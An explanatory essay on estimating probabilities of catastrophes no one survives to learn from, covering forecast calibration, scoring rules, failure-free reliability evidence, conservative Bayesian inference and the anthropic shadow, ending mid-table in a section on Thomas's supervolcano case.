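# How to form calibrated beliefs about risks that no one survives to learn from

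## Why can some risks not be learned from by experience?

People correct most of their beliefs about danger by living through the results. Engineers, for example, change a design after a bridge of that type has fallen. An unsurvivable risk is a hazard whose worst outcome leaves no one able to learn from it and correct course. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a general nuclear war may be another. Governments and researchers still have to decide how much effort such hazards deserve, so they have to roughly estimate how probable the hazards are without ever seeing the event.

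Statisticians, psychologists, safety engineers and philosophers have all worked on this problem, but they lack the regular feedback that rain forecasters get. A forecaster finds out within a day or so whether it rained.

### Forecasts that meet their outcomes

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake just because the day stays dry. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) call a judge calibrated if, over the long run, the share of statements that are true among those given a certain probability equals that probability. For a calibrated judge, about one in ten of the statements given 10% are true. If someone gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 turn out true, something is wrong with the judgments.

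To measure calibration, a researcher collects many forecasts with known outcomes and sorts them into bins by stated probability, such as 60% to 69%. The researcher then plots the share that came true in each bin against the bin's average stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If a forecaster says 80% and is right 70% of the time, the point falls below the line, which indicates overconfidence.

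Weather forecasters do well on this test. Lichtenstein and colleagues report US Weather Bureau rain forecasts from April 1967 to March 1968, where each calibration curve drew on more than 16,800 forecasts. Forecasts for the period just ahead missed the observed frequencies by an average of three percentage points. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million forecasts from three providers at 734 American stations. In the cooler half of the year, the National Weather Service's one-day forecasts averaged 20.1%, and rain or snow came 21.8% of the time. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the service's website usually left out chances of 10% and the researchers had to count every blank as zero. The three-day forecasts averaged only 16.8%, with the same frequency of rain or snow.

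Feedback of this kind can also correct bad calibration. In a 1958 experiment described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and stated their confidence each time. They saw their calibration curves after every session, and by the fifth day their average miscalibration had fallen by 48%. Miscalibration rose by 36% among six others, who saw only an unscored tally of their answers. These groups were tiny, but Benson and Önkal also found that calibration feedback helped, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Without such training, most people are badly calibrated. In the studies covered by the 1976 review, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value of some quantity 98% of the time, but the ranges missed it in 20 to 50% of cases.

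Forecasters can correct probabilities that run too high by relabeling them or by using a better model. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities* (Hamill, 2026) compares a new neural network with a cruder method that treats each hour's rain as independent of the next. When the cruder method gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained only about 77% of the time. A forecaster could read every "90%" as "77%" and be calibrated, but could then hardly ever justify a higher figure. The network instead models how one hour's rain depends on the last, and its 90% forecasts come true about 90% of the time. Both corrections require a long record of past forecasts and their outcomes.

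### Who is left to learn

For an unsurvivable risk there is no such list, and there never will be. How much is missing depends on who is left afterwards.

After extinction, nobody is left to learn. After a permanent collapse of civilisation, some people are still alive, and they may know quite well what went wrong. They could even check the old forecasts against what happened. But they no longer have the science, industry and government needed to act on the lesson, so the second half of the definition is not met, even where the first is.

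Others can still learn from a disaster that destroys a single institution or kills a single crew. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, and a presidential commission studied the accident. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that the investigation revealed a gap between two risk figures. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Competitors can learn similar lessons from a bankrupt bank or a sunken ship. Such losses can be terrible, but outsiders survive to keep a record of them, as they do with rain forecasts.

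### What happens to the score

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The best known is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper by Brier on weather forecasts. It equals (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

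The average score over many forecasts splits into parts, which Bickel and colleagues set out:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes + miscalibration − resolution

The variance measures how hard the events are to predict, which the forecaster can't control. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. A good forecaster needs resolution as well as calibration, because someone who forecasts a 22% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 22% of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

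The Brier score is also "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what he or she really believes. The proof takes one line. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but states *q* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

and the right-hand side is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction within some period a probability of 10%, and another gives it 1%. If people survive the period and grade the forecasts, the first forecaster scores 0.01 and the second 0.0001. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster does better in every period that anyone grades, and a forecast of zero would get a perfect score. This is true even if 10% was the correct probability. The proof above relies on a heavy penalty in the one case in ten where extinction happens, 0.98 for the forecaster who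 gave 1% and 0.81 for the one who gave 10%. Counting both outcomes, the forecaster who gave 10% has the better expected score, 0.0900 against 0.0981. But no one survives extinction to apply the penalty, so the only score anyone records is *q*², which is smallest when *q* is zero.

Another formula does not help. The logarithmic score, also proper, charges a forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened. Where only survival is ever graded, that charge too is lowest for the person who gave extinction no chance. (Some forecasting tournaments reward long-range forecasts on grounds other than the outcome for this reason.)

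People also misjudge forecasters when they check forecasts only after a catastrophe. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 cases and compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to every forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the good forecaster. Over only the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. A public that looks only at disasters will therefore favor forecasters who always predict them. Extinction has the opposite effect, because only survivors can check the forecasts, and they will find that predictions of safety were right. For ordinary forecasts, Lerch and colleagues suggest grouping forecasts by what the forecaster stated and never by what happened, but this works only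 if both outcomes can appear in the record.

Scoring forecasts also has a weakness that would remain even if the record included every outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) cites a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, any probability distribution has a counterpart with almost the same expected score but a different tail, the part that covers the most extreme outcomes. Two forecasters could therefore earn nearly the same scores over a lifetime while disagreeing about the only events that matter here.

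### Evidence without an outcome

A score comes after the event. Most of what people believe about danger, though, comes from evidence that arrives earlier or from elsewhere, and the rule for using it is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

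Before January 1986, someone might have thought the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on any one launch was a hundred times more credible than the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Their prior odds in favour of the engineers would have been 1 to 100. The loss of a shuttle was 1,000 times more probable under the engineers' estimate, so the likelihood ratio would be 1,000 and the posterior odds 10 to 1. That one accident would have raised this person's confidence in the engineers from about 1% to about 91%. A successful launch would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.99 (a 99% chance of success divided by one of almost 100%) and would barely have changed the odds.

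Experience fails for unsurvivable risks because nobody will be alive to make the observation with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Bayes' rule still applies, but people can apply it only to many observations with likelihood ratios of 0.99 each, and to whatever indirect evidence they can find.

Indirect evidence can be very good. Price recounts that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster seals, had warned his managers about the seals six months before the accident. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues concluded that it was too dangerous to fly, but managers overruled them. If the managers had waited for a warm day and the shuttle had come home, no one could have checked the warning against an outcome. It would still have been just as well supported, because the support came from what the engineers knew about cold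 seals. A belief can therefore be well supported, and the probability attached to it sensible, even if no outcome has verified it.

Calibration is a property of many judgments taken together, so it is less obvious what it means for a single belief about such a risk to be calibrated. The most defensible reading is probably that the belief comes from a method whose probabilities match the observed frequencies on questions that do get answered. Whether the method also works on a question that never gets answered is uncertain. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason for worry. Someone whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who learns each outcome before making the next judgment, always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, someone who regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them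 only if he or she also regards them as independent. Estimates of the great catastrophes tend to share assumptions, such as how carefully governments behave, so if one estimate is too low, the others may well be too low as well.

### Do such probabilities mean anything?

Some people conclude that nobody should state these probabilities. In October 2022, when commentators were estimating the probability of a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine, the nuclear scholar Pavel Podvig argued that nuclear strikes are so rare that no one can calculate their frequency, and that turning such a frequency into a probability is meaningless. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied that this objection applies only to the view of probability as a frequency in past cases, and not to the Bayesian view, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence.

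Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, which reports the exchange, grants Baum's point but still sides with the sceptics. Its authors accept that Bayesian reasoning helps people adjust their own estimates, but they object that there is no way to decide between two people's estimates. For example, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at 1 in 100. The authors would rather have analysts treat nuclear war as possible, with a likelihood no one can determine, and work on closing off the paths that lead to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. In a passage quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), they call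 the whole idea of estimating that risk "not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate against.

The usual reply is that any decision about a precaution implies a judgment about probability. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would remove the risk of losing 1,000. For someone who weighs costs against expected losses, it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1 in 1,000. Anyone who declines it is acting as though the probability were lower, even if no one states a number. Price argues more generally that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to using rough and contested probabilities. Casper and colleagues add that demanding hard evidence is not neutral, because it leads policymakers to neglect whatever has no precedent.

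The sceptics seem right that these probability estimates can't be verified, but wrong to call them meaningless. Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates differed by a factor of at least 33, which is a serious problem, and the outcome of the crisis did not settle who was closer. But even the Brookings commentary relies on comparing probabilities. It argues that outsiders probably overestimate the chance of nuclear war, because threats are public while efforts at restraint are often private. That may well be true, but it makes sense only if an estimate can be too high.

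The argument from decisions is also limited because it yields only a bound, which shrinks as the stakes grow. If the loss is large enough, a tiny probability would justify almost any precaution, so anyone who describes a terrible enough disaster can demand whatever they like. Price accepts that this objection is reasonable and answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more modest use of such forecasts. Defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds, and forecasts can help them choose which ones. But judging which contingencies are plausible still requires evidence.

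There is more evidence about these risks than the lack of an observed catastrophe suggests. Power stations and weapons arsenals accumulate years of operation in which the feared event has not happened. Humanity's survival is a much longer record, but it has a defect known as the anthropic shadow, which is that no one could find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented their existence. Near misses show how far events have already gone along a known path to disaster, and smaller disasters give some idea of how often larger ones might come. Scientific arguments can sometimes bound a danger that has never occurred. Forecasters with good records on short-range questions can also judge long-range ones, although it is unclear how reliable their judgment is there. Some hazards may give early signs while there is still time to act.

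## What does a long record without disaster prove?

Suppose a hazard could strike in any year and has not done so for 80 years, which is about how long nuclear weapons have existed without a general nuclear war. Engineers call such a record failure-free evidence. Dividing disasters by years gives a yearly risk of zero. That is too low, since a hazard with a risk of 1 in 200 a year would more likely than not have left the same clean record. Statisticians have several ways of getting a better number out of a count of zero, and the answers differ a good deal. (All of them treat the 80 years as an ordinary sample, although after some disasters there would be nobody left to count the years.)

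### Estimates from a count of zero

The simplest method is to ask how high the risk could be before a clean record would be surprising. Let *p* be the chance of disaster in any one year, the same every year, and let the years be independent of one another. The chance of *n* clean years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the highest risk that still fits the record solves

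(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. So *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With *n* = 80 years, *p* is about 3.75% a year.

This figure is usually called a 95% upper bound. It means that if the true risk were above 3.75%, a record this clean would have had a chance of less than 5%. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the risk is below 3.75%, which is a claim that requires a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) stresses that these two kinds of confidence are radically different, although people make decisions with both.

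The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a prior that treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average of the resulting posterior is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

For 80 years without a disaster, this is 1/82, or 1.2% a year. But Laplace's prior is strange for a rare disaster, because it makes a yearly risk above 50% as likely as one below. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so it puts more weight on risks near 0 and 1. Its average after *n* years without a disaster is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 0.6% for 80 years.

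These figures are lower than 3.75% partly because they are averages and 3.75% is an upper bound. (The 95% upper bound from the Jeffreys prior is about 2.4%.) The factor of two between Laplace and Jeffreys comes entirely from the prior. Both estimates have the form *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), where *a* and *b* act as the numbers of imaginary disasters and imaginary clean years added to the record. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary disaster, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. Adding a tenth of a disaster and one clean year gives 0.12%. Because the record contains no real disasters, the estimate is almost proportional to the number of imaginary ones.

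### What 80 years can tell apart

A clean record is much better at ruling out high risks than at choosing between low ones:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 clean years | Chance of disaster in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

Anyone who thought the yearly risk was 10% should have given up that view long ago, because 80 clean years are about 2,000 times more probable at a risk of 1%. But the likelihood ratio between 0.1% and 1% is only

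(0.999 ÷ 0.99)⁸⁰ ≈ 2.1

so a person who began with even odds between those two risks should now be about 67% confident in the lower one. The two imply very different futures, as the last column shows. A ratio of 20 to 1 between them would take about 330 clean years, and telling 0.01% from 0.1% equally well would take about 3,300.

### Failure rates too low to test

The same arithmetic applies when engineers have to show that a system almost never fails. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so improbable that no one expects any during the operating life of an aircraft type. Regulators translate this into a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, establishing that through testing would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340 years of nonstop flying by a fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

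Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) argued that the reliability required of the most critical software often cannot be demonstrated. Butler and Finelli argued in the same year that operational testing could not establish such low failure rates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022) explains that a system could be worse than required and still pass any test that is practical to run. Western aviation regulators therefore check that developers followed good practice, rather than asking for a statistical demonstration that the software meets the target.

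Testing can work for more modest targets. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when it has to act. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Later tests supported that figure with high confidence. Being 99% confident of it takes 4,602 demands without a failure, which is feasible. Lowering the requirement in this way is hard when the risk is to human survival, because humanity has no backup.

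### The worst prior that fits

When testing alone cannot settle the matter, the conclusion depends partly on the prior, which the assessor should be able to defend. Few people can defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates, but they may be able to defend one point on it, such as "I am 99% sure that this system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands." In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed, the assessor states only that much. The analyst then finds the prior that fits the statement and gives the most pessimistic result.

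Before any testing, the worst prior puts the 99% exactly at 1 in 2,000 and the remaining 1% on a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

which is 21 times the rate that the assessor was 99% sure of. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Strigini (2025) gives a similar example, in which someone is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions but allows a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. That person should expect failure about once in 1,000 missions.

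Clean operation helps quickly at first. A single success rules out a system that always fails, and as successes accumulate, the 1% in the worst prior moves to smaller and smaller failure rates. After 50 clean demands, the probability of failure falls from 0.0105 to 0.000573. But it can never fall below 0.0005, however long the clean run, because the assessor has said nothing about how the 99% is spread below that value. The assessor can get a lower figure by giving some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think experts could defend such a belief about a very simple device more comfortably than a belief about a tiny failure rate. The belief that a nuclear arsenal has no faults would be much harder to defend.

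For self-driving cars, this prior confidence can change the amount of driving needed by hundreds of millions of miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that such cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Strigini (2021) notes that this is 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars. Zhao, Salako and colleagues redid the calculation for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. They used the worst prior, which puts all of the remaining doubt just above the human fatality rate, where it takes the most miles to remove. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, or 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts at 10%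 confidence needs a ratio of 171, or 476 million miles.

The same reasoning applies to the 80 years without disaster. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is at most 0.1%, but can't say how the other 50% is spread over higher risks. After updating by the likelihood ratio of 2.1, that person would be at least 67% confident that the risk is no higher than 1%.

The number of failure-free demands needed to trust a system can depend heavily on the exact shape of the prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered an assessor who wants 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. Under Laplace's uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to failure rates below one in a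 million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands. Assuming the exact shape of the uniform prior, which people often choose for convenience, therefore removes about nine-tenths of the evidence that would otherwise be required.

After one failure, the worst-case requirement rises to 52,320 demands. If the middle range had extended above about 1 in 5,000, no number of failure-free demands after that failure would have been enough to meet the target.

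The worst-case figures these methods produce are deliberately too pessimistic, so anyone who reported them as best estimates would be badly calibrated over many systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that a prior chosen as the worst case for one measure of safety can be too optimistic for another. Conservative inference is probably most useful as a check on someone else's confident conclusion, because it shows how much of the confidence came from the record and how much from the assessor's prior assumptions.

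### When the trials are not independent

All of this arithmetic depends on each trial being independent of the others. In practice failures often cluster, for example because bad weather strains an aircraft for a whole flight. Years of peace aren't independent either, since many of the same governments, weapons and treaties last from one year to the next.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled an assessor who is not certain that test results are independent. The model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the second is higher than the first, failures come in bursts. In the worst case, the assessor's confidence in the system rises with the first clean tests, peaks, and then falls as more clean tests come in.

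The longer a run of successful tests grows, the more it favors the explanation that the tests are strongly correlated over the explanation that they are independent with a very small failure rate. If the tests are so correlated that they all succeed or all fail, a system that passes the first will pass the next million, so a million successes are no more surprising than one. With independent tests, even a very small failure rate eventually makes an unbroken run of successes improbable. In practice, the tests may all have been easy, or the people running them may have missed the failures.

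In one example with 100,000 clean tests, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.000047 if the tests are independent, but doubt about independence can raise it to as much as 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. Confidence does not fall in this way if the system might be entirely free of faults, but it still has a ceiling. By Salako and Zhao's formula, someone who is 70% sure that the system is faultless and assigns a 10% probability to positive correlation between tests cannot exceed 87.5% confidence, however many clean tests follow.

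A few isolated failures among thousands of successes show that the tests aren't perfectly correlated, so later successes count for more. An unsurvivable risk can't provide this evidence, because no one survives the first failure to learn from it. Other evidence would have to show that the years without disaster included some hard tests.

### Small steps

Airlines do put new aircraft into service, and without waiting 340 years. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, try to explain why this can be reasonable. Let *P* be the probability that the aircraft's software has no dangerous faults, and let *q* be its probability of failure per flight if it does have some. The chance of *n* flights without a software disaster is

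*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

which never falls below *P*, however large *n* becomes. A type of aircraft may make 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime, while testing before certification may provide only about 1,000. That is far too few to say much about the second term over a whole lifetime. But it may be enough for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months are clean, they add to the record and support the next six months with a larger fleet.

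In a 2022 paper on this kind of staged deployment, Bishop and colleagues calculated that an assessor who is 90% sure a system is faultless can be about 95% confident, even under the worst prior, that it will run without a mishap for five times as long as it already has. If a fleet grows at a steady rate, later years contain more driving, so one year without a mishap supports that confidence for only about another year and a half.

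These steps shrink quickly when the prior is weaker. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure that a system is faultless can be 95% confident of safe operation for just a fifth as long as the past record. So someone who gave even odds that a hazard was impossible could, in the worst case, use 80 years without disaster to be 95% confident about only the next 16. To be that confident about a period a hundred times as long as the record, the assessor must have been about 95% sure at the start, and the record adds almost nothing.

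Staged deployment also relies on someone being able to stop it after a failure. In the model, one mishap destroys all confidence in the system, which is reasonable for a car company that can take its fleet off the road. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) similarly argue that the risk of releasing cars whose safety is still uncertain may be tolerable if feedback after release can be relied on to reduce the uncertainty aggressively.

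Expanding a system's use in small steps loses most of its value if the first failure is final. Suppose again that a system has a 90% chance of being faultless and a 10% chance of having a fault that will make it fail if it runs for long enough. Going slowly does not change that 10%. A faulty car design that is introduced slowly fails while the fleet is small, and people then fix or withdraw it, but with an unsurvivable hazard the first failure does all the damage. Delay still has some value because it gives people time to look for faults in other ways, but completing stages without a failure does not make a faulty system any safer.

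### When something changes

The formulas so far also assume that the risk stays constant. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up shortly after launch in 1996, carried guidance software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The new rocket followed a different path, which produced values the old code could not handle. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini put the probability that the original control system would destroy the rocket at 100%. Ariane 4's successful flights had not revealed this because none had tested the software under the new conditions.

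After a system changes, the value of its old record depends on how sure people are that the change did not make it less safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car with 69 million clean miles, just enough to satisfy their confident assessor, that the company then updates. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles all count and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million clean miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the old version but can judge the new one only by comparison with it.

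*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studied a gentler change. In its example, a car has driven through autumn and winter and now has to drive in the same city in spring and summer. Difficult situations should fall from 14% of the total to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that the risk is no worse than before. Even so, 1,000 failure-free driving situations from the old season count for only as much as about 120 from the new one. If the car already has 200 failure-free situations from the new season, adding the 1,000 old ones raises confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84.4% to about 89.9%. As more old situations are added, confidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's starting beliefs.

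Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) that a catastrophic failure normally leads to a redesign, which makes the old failure data obsolete. The current version of almost any dangerous system therefore has no catastrophic failures on its record, even if it will later fail.

Eighty years is a long time for conditions to stay the same when a hazard depends on technology and politics. If only the last ten years resemble the present, Laplace's rule gives a yearly risk of 8.3% instead of 1.2%, and the 95% upper bound rises to about 26%. Few people would discard the other 70 years completely. At the exchange rate in the 2026 example, they would count as about eight more years, which lowers Laplace's estimate to 5%. But there is no particular reason to apply that rate to nuclear war, and a better one has to come from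 knowledge of what changed, because the clean record cannot provide it.

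## Does our own survival bias the record of past catastrophes?

If a hazard kills everyone when it strikes, anyone who looks back will find that it has never struck, whether the yearly risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Some researchers conclude that such a record makes the world look safer than it is. They attribute this to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when some outcomes would have left no one to observe them. They call the past catastrophes it hides the anthropic shadow.

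The question matters most for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because their records go back millions of years and would be very reassuring if we could take them at face value.

### The case for a correction

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, start with a single possible catastrophe. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which by one hypothesis reduced humanity to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. Let *P* be the chance that such an eruption happens in some stretch of the past, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. People can be here today in two ways. Either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − *P*, or there was one and they survived, which has probability *PQ*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an eruption happened, given that people are here, is

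*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This is lower than *P* whenever eruptions can be fatal. Dividing *P* by it gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) ÷ *Q*

Suppose the chance of an eruption is 0.5 per million years and the chance of surviving one is 0.1. The probability that survivors have an eruption in their past million years is then 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1 in 11. This gives an overconfidence parameter of 5.5, which Ćirković and colleagues take to mean that the real probability is 5.5 times what people would estimate from history. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already given the same figure and called it a gross error in the risk estimate.

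The parameter grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier. With *Q* at 0.01 it is 50.5, and as *Q* approaches zero it goes to infinity. Ćirković and colleagues therefore reject any estimate drawn from history if the event in question would be sure to kill everyone. (They use this to attack a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders.)

They expect the bias to affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are poorly understood, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth in the last million years, no one would be here to find the crater, so they argue that the absence of such a crater does not show that such impacts are very improbable. The bias has less effect on evidence from further away, such as counts of exploding stars in other galaxies, because those explosions did not endanger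 the astronomers counting them.

### Estimates built to avoid the shadow

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that Earth's 4 billion years of life do not rule out that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every 10,000 years and that ours has been extremely lucky. If survival is not evidence, researchers need a fact about the past that survival did not guarantee, and Tegmark and Bostrom thought they had one.

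For some hazards, we can look at neighbouring planets. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and people on Earth could have survived to notice if one had. This does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere, because the light from it would arrive at the same time as the destruction.

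Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often vacuum decay could occur at most. If τ is the average time between sterilising events, a region of space survives for a time *t* with probability *e*^(−*t*/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long enough to form a planet as late as Earth, so most observers should find themselves on older planets. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with an estimate of when habitable planets formed and concluded that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, 1.6 billion at 99% and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. This means at most about one sterilising event per billion years. The bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or anything else that depends on human technology.

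Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected almost at once to the use of the formation date. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that does not exist yet. For hazards like that, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its next 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so its formation date gives no information about the rate of catastrophes. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, concluded that this error invalidated the result. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also stop new planets from forming. In the longer version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in a first draft, and they rely on the formation date for vacuum decay in particular.

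Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of human survival to estimate how high the natural extinction risk could plausibly be. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). A species facing a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year would last 200,000 years only about one time in a million, and one facing a risk of 1 in 87,000 would last that long about one time in ten. They conclude that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting the 2 million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000. These bounds do not cover human-made risks, which our ancestors did not face.

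They then tested whether the shadow could bias the estimate. Suppose that a species must develop language, writing or science before it can study its own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the upper bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that completed the step before dying out would have done so early. If the typical species died out within 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to develop, the rare species that developed it would have a history of only about 1,000 years, whereas humans have a history of about 200,000.

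The result changes if science always takes the same long time to develop, for example 200,000 years. Every scientist would then see at least 200,000 years of past survival, so in this model the record provides no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed timetable implausible, since almost everything in biology and culture involves some chance.

### What the 5.5 measures

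Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that none of these corrections was needed. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) uses a case called Supervolcano. One person lives on Earth in each generation. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability *P*, and life survives each eruption with probability *Q*. Jack belongs to a late generation and knows *Q*. He learns from the rocks that eruptions came before a fraction *f* of the generations so far. Should he think that *P* is close to *f*, or much higher?

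Thomas answers that it is close to *f*, as long as there have been many generations. The 5.5 is correct when Jack knows *P* and has to predict the frequency. If he were told that *P* is 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions in only about 1 in 11 past periods, because histories with more eruptions would probably have ended before he came along. But Jack knows the frequency and has to infer *P* from it, so he also needs to consider how likely anyone was to survive under each value of *P*.

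Imagine a million planets with *P* = 1/2 and a million with *P* = 1/11. All of them go through 11 periods, and *Q* is 0.1 everywhere.

| | *P* = 1/2 | *P* = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after 11 periods | 1,393 | 391,035 |
| Still inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 537 | 38,554 |

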